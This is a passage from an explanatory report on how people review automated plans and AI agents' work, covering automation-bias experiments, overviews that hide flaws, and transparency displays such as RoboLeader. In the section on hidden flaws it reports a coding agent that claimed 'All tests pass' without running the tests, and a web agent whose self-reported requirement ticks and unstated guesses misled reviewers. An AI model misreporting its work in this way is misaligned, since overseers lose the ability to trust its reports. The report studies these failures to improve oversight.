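The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, so in principle they can make up for a planner that doesn't allow for this, but the pilots who received a suggestion were less likely to use that knowledge. Smith and colleagues, who also tested 27 airline dispatchers, conclude that a recommendation early in a person's own thinking affects how they assess the situation and evaluate the alternatives. A poor recommendation can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

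The same thing could happen with the delivery drone. Suppose the planner counts on a forecast tailwind that cuts the flight home from 40 units of battery to 25. The whole trip then takes 95 of the 100 units, so the plan looks workable, but the drone will run out of battery on the way home if the tailwind doesn't arrive. An operator who plans the trip one leg at a time reaches B with 30 units left and has to ask whether that is enough to get home, a natural moment to think about the wind, while an operator who receives the finished plan sees that the drone will land with 5 units to spare.

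Designers can overlook the same uncertainty. Layton and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would make pilots think less about forecast errors, but they realized that this affected the first case only when they watched pilots use the tool. They admit that they had made the same oversight as the pilots in the automatic group.

### Distrusting the planner may not be enough

If operators approve bad plans because they trust the planner too much, showing them that it makes mistakes should help. Frame, Armstrong and Schlessman (2022), in *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, asked 247 online participants to check truck routes from four simulated planners. The goal was to earn as much as possible by assigning each long-haul truck up to three adjoining delivery regions and each short-haul truck up to two. Participants saw four maps, each with a different planner's proposal, which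 they could revise. The proposals earned 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the best possible total. The researchers designed the flawed proposals to look plausible but to have problems that a novice could find by checking carefully.

Participants trusted the perfect planner more than the 40% one, and their trust rankings of the four planners broadly followed accuracy. Yet their final routes were significantly worse with any of the three flawed planners than with the perfect one. Frame and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the proposal even when they distrusted it, starting from its assignments and not changing them enough.

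The results are also consistent with a simpler explanation. Someone given a perfect plan can get a perfect score by leaving it alone, while someone given a flawed plan has to find and fix the mistakes, so final scores would differ even if the proposals had no effect on anyone's judgement. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a group that planned the routes without a proposal. Anchoring should also have made the 40% proposals more harmful than the 80% ones, but the researchers report differences only between the perfect planner and the rest.

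The planner's accuracy explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in participants' scores on the first two maps and had no significant effect on the last two. Trust in the planner fell over the same period, so participants may have begun to rely less on its proposals.

Checking the plans did not help participants much. Their average scores on the four maps ranged from 72.5% to 76.9%. If the four planners appeared equally often, the proposals themselves averaged 70%. Assuming both figures use the same scale, people who approved everything unread would then have scored only a few points lower. Participants who said they knew a lot about algorithms or route planning trusted the planners more and scored lower, with correlations of −0.34 and −0.23 between familiarity and score. Participants rated their own expertise in an online survey, so professional dispatchers might behave differently.

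### Showing the conditions or recommending an action

A machine can help without proposing a plan. Designers distinguish a status display, which shows conditions, from a command display, which shows the operator what to do. For the drone, "headwind on the flight home" is a status message and "return to base after A" is a command.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared status displays with command displays. Each of 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches on which ice affected the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display, and nine had no aid. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid when it was inaccurate. Inaccurate information hurt performance most when it came as a command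 and when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

This comparison includes an unaided group, which the truck study lacked, so it shows that wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. But the pilots were flying under time pressure, and an operator with ten minutes to read a plan has more chance to catch a mistake.

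A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested for the same pattern across many kinds of work. It ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated those ranks with people's performance. People using more automated versions tended to perform better when the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51) and worse when it failed and they had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that only gathers or interprets information with automation that also selects an action (0.68 and −0.90), although the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments.

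The typical problem in plan review is a planner that keeps running and proposes something bad, rather than one that breaks down. The meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as a sign of lost situation awareness. Its correlation between automation and situation awareness was weaker, at −0.29, and that figure mixes such errors with questionnaire scores. The method also used only the order of the results and whether they were statistically significant, so it can't measure how much worse people performed. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis selected its studies reasonably, but they doubt that such experimental data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system.

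One experiment suggests that advice can have a strong effect even when it doesn't recommend an action. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern for ten remotely monitored patients from 0 to 10. Everyone saw a chart of each patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely the patient was to need emergency care, the AI's notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

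Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, and it collapsed even when the AI's own notes did not support the prediction. The notes had very little influence on people's ratings. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

The red bar described the patient's condition and recommended nothing, so by the usual definition it was a status display. But it gave a conclusion, and that seems to have mattered because it let people skip weighing the evidence. If a designer replaces "return to base after A" with "battery risk: low", the command is gone, but an operator may still accept the conclusion without checking the battery figures.

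### When suggestions do more good than harm

Automated suggestions can also help operators. In the second flight-planning case, the pilots could go either side of a storm, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with one of the 20 who had the computer's help. The southern route used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. In the third case, another sketching pilot avoided the poor route by flying east around the entire storm system, which used 24% more fuel than the western route. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder summarise the flight-planning work as showing that the tool improved people's average performance at finding fuel-efficient routes, but occasionally made some users do worse.

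Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on how often the planner is wrong and on what its mistakes cost. Let e be the share of suggestions that are flawed, b the average gain from a sound suggestion and h the average loss from a flawed one, both measured against what the operator would have done alone. Then

net gain per suggestion = (1 − e)b − eh

and suggestions help on balance as long as

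e < b ÷ (b + h)

In the nurses' results, b is about 55 and h about 100, so the AI could be wrong up to about 35% of the time before people would do better without its predictions. But this calculation uses the nurses' ratings of concern rather than patient outcomes, and a missed emergency can harm patients far more than a correct prediction helps them.

Suppose a sound suggestion saves the drone's operator $2 of time and a crash costs $1,000. Suppose also that operators would make the fatal plan themselves 10% of the time, but approve it 40% of the time when the planner suggests it, as the pilots did with the eastern route. Each flawed suggestion then raises the chance of a crash by 30 percentage points, at an average cost of $300. The break-even error rate is 2 ÷ 302, or about one flawed plan in 150, so a planner that is right 99% of the time would do more harm than good.

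The error rate for this calculation can't come from the flight-planning experiment, because the researchers chose the third case for its poor suggestion. A company could estimate the rate by testing its planner, but a brittle planner fails mostly in situations that its designers didn't anticipate, and they are likely to leave those out of the tests too. The 40% can also vary. Operators who see hundreds of sound plans in a row may check the next one less carefully, so a more accurate planner could produce fewer flawed plans but have a larger share of them approved.

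## Which flaws does an overview hide?

Operators can't find a flaw that depends on a fact the display leaves out, however carefully they read. An overview leaves out most facts on purpose, so it hides some flaws completely, and designers can work out in advance which ones.

### One description, many plans

An overview gives many plans the same short description. For the delivery drone, "deliver to A, deliver to B, return" covers every flight that visits both customers in that order, at any speed and by any route. The flawed plan, which needs 110 units from a battery holding 100, fits this description. So does a slower flight that uses 95 units and gets home.

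| Display | Sound plan (95 units) | Flawed plan (110 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | deliver to A, deliver to B, return | deliver to A, deliver to B, return |
| Battery after each leg | 70, 40, 5 | 65, 30, −10 |
| Lowest battery level | 5 | −10 |

A display gives each plan π a description f(π). If f(sound plan) = f(flawed plan), the operator has no basis for treating the two differently. Among plans that share a description, the operator will therefore reject flawed ones (H) and sound ones (F) at the same rate, so d′ is zero. Reading the display more carefully doesn't help. Outside knowledge helps only if it distinguishes the two plans. Knowing that B is far away, for example, doesn't help, because it makes the operator warier of both.

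A display reveals a flaw only if it describes the flawed plan differently from a sound version of the same plan. The length of the description matters little. The line "lowest battery level: −10" is shorter than the overview, but it shows that the drone would run out of power. The same line would look normal if the drone had enough power but flew through closed airspace, so a display can reveal one flaw and hide another.

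Even if the descriptions of the two flights differ, the operator may still miss the flaw. Full logs would differ, for example in the speed on each leg, but the operator would have to notice the speeds and work out how they affect the battery.

### What an abstract plan guarantees

Planning software also uses abstraction, mainly to save computing time. *Sound Abstraction of Probabilistic Actions in The Constraint Mass Assignment Framework* (2013) distinguishes several kinds. One kind replaces a set of alternative actions with a single abstract action. For example, "fly to A" can stand for every possible route to A. Another kind replaces a sequence of actions with a single action, so "fly to A" can also stand for a climb, a cruise and a descent.

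An early planner called ABSTRIPS first made a plan that ignored some of the conditions for each action, then added steps to satisfy them. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) warns that the abstract plan may not solve the real problem, and advises treating it as a hint about where to search. Abstract plans are guaranteed to be fillable only if what researchers call the downward refinement property holds. According to *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011), designers can rarely be sure that it does in real planning problems.

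An overview can hide side effects. *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017) gives an example in which one abstract step achieves q and the next achieves the goal, r. This appears to be a solution, but the summaries leave out some of the effects that the detailed steps may have, and these can conflict. The software therefore looks for a detailed version that works and discards the abstract plan if it finds none. Similarly, the drone's overview gives the main effect of each flight, a delivered parcel, but omits the 35 units of battery used.

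Some abstractions guarantee that every valid high-level plan has at least one detailed version that works. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024), this holds for any abstraction that meets the paper's definition of soundness. In the paper's example, a high-level plan moves a shipment along two routes and then delivers it, where "deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and getting a signature. But an operator approves the one version the planner chose, which may not work. For example, the proposed drone flight runs out of battery, even though the slower flight can visit A and B and return on 100 units.

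### Six kinds of hidden flaw

Overviews tend to hide six kinds of flaw. They overlap (a wrong speed can also drain a battery, for example), but they call for different additions to the display.

| Flaw | Drone example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | The drone releases the parcel at 20 metres instead of 2 | The value beside its allowed range |
| Wrong order | The battery swap comes after the second delivery instead of before it | The sequence, with what each step depends on |
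| Shared resource | Each flight is affordable, but together they need 110 units | A running total |
| Timing | The drone reaches B after the customer has closed | Arrival times beside opening hours |
| Unstated assumption | The planner counts on a tailwind | A list of assumptions |
| Failed search | The planner found no wind forecast for the route and used a default | A list of what it looked for and did not find |

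A robot plan in *SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily an overview can omit a parameter. A participant asked the robot to empty two cups into a bowl and put each one back upright where it had been. In the high-level plan, both halves end with the robot moving the cup and releasing it. The detailed plan adds coordinates, apparently in metres. The gripper releases the second cup 2 centimetres above the height at which it picked it up, but it releases the first cup 8 centimetres above its pickup height, and a fall from there could tip the cup over.

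A display can also list every step without showing how the steps connect. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed a task. In some sessions, participants had the chat, which included a checklist of steps and the final output. In others, they also had a graph of the steps, with arrows showing how data flowed between them, and could open each step to see its inputs and outputs. Participants judged correctly in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph and in 15 of 23 with it.

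| Error | Caught with chat only | Caught with the graph as well |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The separate list of non-fiction books was missing | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a job candidate's fictional location as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

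The pattern fits the abstraction argument, though each cell has only five or six sessions. Swapped destinations change the arrows, so the flawed run's graph differs from a sound run's, whereas a fictional town in a CV produces the same graph as a real one. The unused reviews also changed the graph, by removing an arrow, but most people still overlooked it. Because every run contained an error, Wu and colleagues could not measure how often people wrongly rejected sound runs, and a display that merely made people suspicious would also have scored well.

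Omissions are hard to notice, even for people looking for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng et al., 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written chain of reasoning about a moral situation and judged whether it contained an error. They flagged 69% of the chains that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented facts, but only 39% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 16% of the sound chains. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.5 for contradictions and 0.75 for omissions. Some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to state, which would make the omissions look harder to detect than they were.

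*Fault trees: sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* reports the same problem with fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories. People were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out, and they considered a branch more important when it appeared as two separate branches. A designer who splits one step of an overview into two may therefore draw attention to it without adding any information.

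An overview can also hide a flaw by being false, which may happen when a language-model agent writes its own summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined thousands of real coding sessions with a median of 59 actions each. The agent's closing summary typically made four claims and referred to about 9% of its actions. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files and never run them. A false summary like this gives the flawed version the same description as the sound one.

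### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm with some experience with agents. Participants mostly judged finished work rather than plans awaiting approval. The agent's answers also came with evidence such as screenshots, which a plan can't offer before it is carried out.

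In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves on three tasks at once, with a long trace that listed each action and summarised groups of actions. The final result was wrong in one of nine finished attempts at ordering a pizza, five of ten at collecting tuna recipes, and ten of twelve at calculating a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

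In the aquarium task, the agent also assumed, without saying so, that the family did not live in Washington State, and only two participants noticed. On a similar question about the Seattle Children's Museum, it consistently assumed that the family did live there. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues attribute the difference to the websites. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium requires visitors to tick a box to claim residency. An overview step such as "Compare the annual pass with daily tickets" would describe the agent's work under either assumption.

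The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written account of the answer, with phrases that linked to screenshots as citations
- a list of requirements, ticked if the agent had met them, and of assumptions it had made

Participants judged three results with each display, two of them wrong and one right. They could always open the full trace.

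| Display | Wrong results caught | Right results accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited text | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

One possible explanation for the ranking is that a list of requirements changes when the agent fails to meet one, while a flowchart of its actions often doesn't. One participant preferred the list because "it showed what it seemed to be unable to find". But each display had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder ones. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 catches out of 23.

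The scoring also differed between displays. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which counted as catching the error for both wrong results shown with cited text, but for only one of the two shown with each of the other displays. Participants had therefore not always approved the wrong results that were scored as uncaught.

For the third study, the researchers linked each item in the list of requirements and assumptions to the relevant text and screenshot in the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers report differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

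| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on errors that people found | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Accuracy on all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

People found errors faster with the new interface, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. All three intervals are wide, and the one for speed includes zero.

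Participants were slightly more accurate with the new interface because they rejected no correct answers, whereas they rejected two with the ordinary trace. The reported averages imply that they caught no more errors, accepting 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display.

The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met one, the participant saw a tick. A list of requirements shows a failure only if whoever fills it in has detected it. Participants could also redo the task in their own browser, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't do this in everyday life.

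### The "reasonable process" error

Six of the 12 people in the second study justified accepting a wrong result by pointing to the agent's process. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." This is the "reasonable process" error, in which people accept a wrong result because they would have taken similar steps.

An overview usually looks the same whether a sensible process was carried out well or badly. "Find the daily prices, find the annual price, compare" fits both an agent that found the youth price and one that guessed it. Someone who compares an overview with their own approach therefore checks only that the planner chose the kind of steps they would choose. The air traffic controllers who preferred advice resembling their own solutions were making a similar comparison, but they could see the whole solution.

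That check does catch some flaws. One participant correctly rejected a list of family hikes because the flowchart had no step for checking whether the reviewers had children. An overview can reveal a missing step, but it gives little evidence of whether the planner carried out the other steps properly.

The more often flawed plans have reasonable-looking steps, the less those steps should reassure an operator. Suppose 95% of sound plans and 80% of flawed ones have them. Seeing such steps then multiplies the odds that the plan is sound by 95 ÷ 80, or about 1.2. If half of all plans are sound, the probability rises from 50% to 54%, which hardly justifies approval.

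Evidence from another setting is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The table shows acceptance rates for four of the five groups, calculated from the published results. Each group had 25 people.

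| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but the figures only partly support this. Seeing the model's reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong ones by 2, so people became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Arguments for and against lowered acceptance of wrong answers the most, by about six points. The group that saw a summary of the model's reasoning accepted about 52% of wrong answers, almost the same as the group that saw no explanation. Each group made about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of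 five or six points could easily be chance.

In the third Magentic-UI study, participants cited a reasonable process as their justification less often than in the second. One participant still reasoned this way with the new display, accepting a result because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

### Feeling informed and catching flaws

An overview can make operators feel that they understand a plan without helping them find its flaws. Researchers often measure only the feeling. Schroder and colleagues asked 35 people to plan a tabletop task for the two robot arms, such as setting a table or clearing cups into a box. A language model turned their instructions into a list of high-level actions, like "pick and place", each made up of low-level actions such as moving to a position or closing the gripper. Everyone did the same task three times, with three versions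 of the software in varying order:

- no visible plan
- a list of the high-level actions, with the arm and object for each
- the full version, in which people could also expand the list, step through it and edit the details

In all three versions, people could run the plan in a simulation before using the real robots.

On average, people rated transparency 4.34 out of 7 with no plan and 4.77 with the full version, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.026). Ratings for the high-level list did not differ significantly from either. People also felt more in control with the full version than with no plan, but they reported a higher workload with it than with the list alone (38 versus 30 out of 100).

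Schroder and colleagues infer that a high-level list is not enough and that people need to interact with the details. This goes further than the results allow, since the full version did not significantly beat the list on transparency or control either. The full version also combined three features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the details from the effect of editing them.

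Task success did not differ significantly between the versions. It was the experiment's closest measure of whether people caught flaws, but a rough one. The researchers planted no flaws, so they could not count the ones people missed. Participants could also succeed without reading the plan, by watching the simulation and correcting what went wrong. They ran the simulation about eight times with the full version and four or five times with the others.

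The transparency questionnaire included statements such as "It is clear to me what the robot does." An operator who read the drone's plan as "deliver to A, deliver to B, return" could agree with that statement without knowing that the drone will run out of battery.

Comprehension tests measure understanding better than feelings do. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), people answered 95% of questions about coding agents' traces correctly with a new visual display and 76% with the agent's ordinary log. Some questions asked where an error was. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people looked up facts about an agent's work, averaging 93% with a new interface and 80% with an existing one. But in both tests, the questions told people what to look for.

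Neither test measured wrong approvals. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) proposes an experiment that would measure them. Reviewers of code written by agents would see the changes alone, the agent's full trace, or evidence extracted from the trace. The main measure would be how often they approve incorrect changes.

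## When does more information about a plan increase wrong approvals?

An overview hides flaws by leaving out facts, so adding facts often helps. But in one US Army experiment, operators approved fewer bad routes when the display showed the planner's reason for each suggestion, and the number rose when it also showed the age of the planner's information. The usual explanation is that the operators had too much to read. Another possible explanation is that they couldn't tell what the extra fact meant, which would call for a clearer display rather than a shorter one.

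### A model of transparency

Much of this research uses the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. The model lists what a machine should show to support each of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, describes the model's levels. The table adds an example from the delivery drone to these descriptions.

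| Level | What the display shows | Drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner's goals, current state and proposed actions | Deliver to A, deliver to B, return |
| 2 | Its reasons, including constraints and trade-offs | One trip is quicker than two trips with a battery swap |
| 3 | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The drone will land with 5 units of battery if the forecast tailwind arrives |

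Transparency is different from level of detail. The drone's 60-line log is only level 1 because every line describes an action. The level 3 example is a single line, but it is the only one of the three examples that shows that the planner is relying on a tailwind.

The levels are kinds of information, and an operator doesn't always need all of them. Jessie Chen's group suggests that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the likely outcome. Researchers also define the upper levels differently. In the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, the level after "reasons" added a predicted outcome in some, a statement of uncertainty in one and the age of a report in another. A result for the highest level in one study may therefore be weak evidence about the highest level in another.

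### The RoboLeader convoy

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments with RoboLeader, a simulated planner that suggests routes for a convoy. In the first, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised three vehicles in a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible hazards on the planned route, such as fog or a bomb. A commander sent the operator messages saying whether a hazard was real or had cleared. As the convoy approached each hazard, RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the operator accepted or rejected it.

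Each participant judged 18 suggestions over three half-hour missions. Twelve suggestions were right. In the other six cases, the convoy should have stayed on its original route, which participants could work out from the map and the commander's messages. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats, ignore messages meant for other units and answer questions about the situation. A message arrived about every 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but the simulation then paused so they could take their time deciding.

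Wright and colleagues divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only a recommendation to change the route. The second also saw the reason, such as dense fog in the area. The third saw the reason and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

| Message | Wrong approvals (mean of 6) | Rate | Wrong rejections (mean of 12) | Rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
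| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 54% | 0.85 | 7% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| With the reason | 1.14 | 19% | 1.10 | 9% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| With the reason and its age | 2.65 | 44% | 0.75 | 6% | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The group that saw only the reason made significantly fewer wrong approvals than either other group (p = 0.001 and p = 0.016). Wrong rejections did not differ significantly between groups. People within each group varied widely. Eight people approved all six bad suggestions, six of them in the group without reasons. Seventeen approved none, and 15 of them had seen reasons.

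The reason gave operators no new facts, because the map already showed the hazard. It may have helped by putting the relevant fact next to the recommendation. Someone who reads "dense fog" there is probably more likely to remember the commander's message that the fog has lifted. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Better judgement or less willingness to approve?

The last two columns of the table are calculated from the average error rates. The d′ column measures how well operators distinguished good plans from bad ones, and a higher c means they were more willing to approve. Adding the reason improved discrimination and made operators less willing to approve. Adding the reason's age partly reversed both changes.

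The definitions of d′ and c imply a simple relationship with H, the share of flawed plans that the operator rejects:

z(H) = d′ ÷ 2 − c

So wrong approvals rise whenever c rises by more than half the increase in d′. A display that makes operators better at judging plans can still lead them to approve more bad ones if it also makes them much more willing to approve.

In the convoy experiment, d′ fell by about 0.5 and c rose by about 0.5 when the display added the age of the information. By this formula, greater willingness to approve accounts for roughly two thirds of the change in z(H), and poorer discrimination for the rest. This split is uncertain because Wright and colleagues give lower averages for wrong rejections in the same three groups (0.75, 0.93 and 0.34) when they later compare their two experiments. With those figures, willingness to approve accounts for more than four fifths.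 Both calculations also treat each group as one typical operator, although some people approved everything and others approved no bad suggestions.

Approving when in doubt may have been sensible here. Wright and colleagues told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe as the original, and nothing on the map contradicted this. An operator who couldn't tell whether a report was out of date could take the detour without any apparent risk. For the drone, approving is the risky choice, so an operator with the same doubt might well reject the plan. How operators respond to an unclear fact probably depends on which option seems safer.

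### Adding facts about the alternative route

In the second experiment, 60 new people did the same task, but the map also showed hazards on the suggested route. The messages with reasons were much longer because they listed the hazards on both routes and how heavily RoboLeader had weighted each one, such as a possible bomb (high), a possible sniper (medium) and dense fog (low). The third group also saw the age of each report.

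| Message | Wrong approvals (mean of 6) | Rate | Wrong rejections (mean of 12) | Rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 1.00 | 17% | 3.75 | 31% | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| With the reasons | 0.90 | 15% | 3.80 | 32% | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| With the reasons and their ages | 1.50 | 25% | 3.10 | 26% | 1.3 | 0.0 |

Giving reasons made little difference this time, and none of the differences in error rates between the three groups was statistically significant. The change from the first experiment was larger. Among people who saw only a recommendation, wrong approvals fell from 54% in that experiment to 17% in this one, where the map showed hazards on both routes. Wright and colleagues initially call this strong evidence that knowing more about the environment reduces complacency.

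However, wrong rejections rose from 7% to 31%, and d′ barely changed. The extra facts seem to have made people more reluctant to accept any detour, without making them much better at recognising the bad ones. Participants averaged 13.2 correct decisions out of 18, compared with 14.1 in the first experiment. Among those who saw reasons, the average fell from about 16 to 13.3, a statistically significant drop.

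Wright and colleagues explain that the map typically showed one hazard on the original route and two on the alternative, which gave people more reasons to reject the detour. They conclude that the low number of wrong approvals is not very informative on its own.

### Too much information or unclear information?

The display for the third group in the first experiment, often used as an example of "too much transparency", added just one number, the time of each report. Wright and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they explained what the time meant but didn't tell participants how old a report had to be before they should doubt it. A four-hour-old report of fog may be useless, while a report of a blocked road may still be accurate after four hours.

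Either the volume or the ambiguity of the information could therefore explain the wrong approvals. In a separate analysis of participants' eye movements, *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) conclude that people who were given no reasons were probably complacent, while those given the most information were more likely overwhelmed by its "amount and/or type", which leaves both explanations open.

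The second experiment gives some evidence for overload, since people with lower working memory scores made more wrong approvals. But working memory explained only about 8% of the variation, and when people were split into high and low scorers, the two groups did not reliably differ in how many bad suggestions they rejected.

Overload explains other results from the first experiment less well. People who saw the age of the information took about as long to decide as those who saw only the reason (8.1 and 7.5 seconds on average). They did not report a higher overall workload. They did report less time pressure and frustration, but these differences could be due to chance because the researchers compared six such ratings. Wright and colleagues suggest that this group may have disengaged from the route decisions and put more effort into watching their surroundings.

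This group's other ratings and scores did not reveal the problem. They trusted RoboLeader more than the group that saw only the reason, and they scored higher on questions about what the convoy had passed. A designer who judged the displays by trust and awareness of surroundings would have preferred the one that more than doubled the number of wrong approvals.

The second experiment also provides some evidence against overload as the explanation. Its third group received several reasons, weights and ages in each message, yet approved 25% of the bad suggestions, compared with 44% for the third group in the first experiment. But operators in the second experiment were more inclined to reject all suggestions, which could have hidden any effect of overload.

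Extra information can also lead people to rely on the wrong source. In *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) asked people to choose routes for a team of soldiers with limited resources. When the screen showed the most information, participants did not agree on which source to use, and many preferred one unsuitable for completing the mission. They were choosing routes themselves rather than approving a machine's plan, but a convoy operator who focused on a report's age instead of the commander's latest message would be making a similar mistake.

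To separate volume from ambiguity, an experimenter would have to vary them independently. Here is how that might look for the drone:

| Amount of information | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| One item | "Wind forecast: 3 hours old" | "Wind forecast: out of date" |
| Seven items | The ages of the wind forecast and six other inputs | "Out of date" for the wind forecast and "current" for six other inputs |

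The RoboLeader experiments can't separate the effects of volume and ambiguity, because they never included an added fact of the same length with an obvious meaning. If volume is the problem, operators should make more wrong approvals with seven items than with one, even when the labels are clear, whereas if ambiguity is the problem, they should make more with the unclear labels, even when there is only one item.

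### When more transparency helped

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) found that participants playing operators who send uncrewed vehicles on missions did better when the planner was more transparent. The planner recommended one of two plans, and participants had to check the recommendation against the commander's intentions, the vehicles' capabilities and new messages.

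The basic display showed only the plans. The next added the factors the planner used, such as a vehicle's speed or how well its sensors would cover the area. The fullest display also showed what was uncertain, using see-through symbols and statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

According to Bhaskara, operators accepted 87% of sound recommendations when the display included reasons for them, 11 percentage points more than with the basic display. Adding uncertainty information brought the figure to 89%, which was not a reliable improvement. Neither addition slowed operators down or increased their reported workload.

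The fullest display gave operators much more to read than a single timestamp, but it showed them which part of the plan was in doubt. This fits the ambiguity explanation better than the volume explanation. The evidence is indirect, because the two experiments also differed in their tasks, displays and choices.

These figures cover only sound plans, so they don't show how often operators rejected bad ones. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen, Selkowitz and colleagues, 2017) reports that user testing showed better trust calibration as well as better performance. Calibrated trust means trusting sound plans and distrusting flawed ones, so operators probably became better at telling the two apart, not just more willing to approve plans.

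People's opinions of uncertainty displays don't reliably match their performance with them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a test of another interface for uncrewed vehicles, reports that when the display showed uncertainty, operators' performance rose but usability seemed to fall. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not increase trust further. A designer who removed the uncertainty because operators found it awkward could remove something useful.

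Bhaskara's review compared five studies of this kind. Showing reasons generally improved performance, while the effects of adding further information varied. The effects on trust were especially inconsistent. In Mercado's experiment, trust rose only when the display showed uncertainty, but in another study, showing reasons raised trust and showing uncertainty did not. The review concluded that some transparency helps but too much can reduce performance.

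The evidence on wrong approvals for the second half of that summary is thin. Only three of the five studies asked people to accept or reject a machine's recommendation. Two of the five, both by Wright and colleagues, found that extra information made performance worse, but one of them was the route-choice study, which had no recommendation to approve. The evidence therefore comes from a single RoboLeader group, the 20 people who saw the age of a report. Their result is a good reason to test additional facts before showing them to operators, but it can't establish a general limit on how much a display should contain.

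### NASA's diversion planner

NASA developed a planner that recommends a runway at another airport, and a route to it, when an aircraft can't land at its planned destination. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested the planner with 12 airline pilots, who acted as ground staff and each had to divert 36 aircraft under time pressure.

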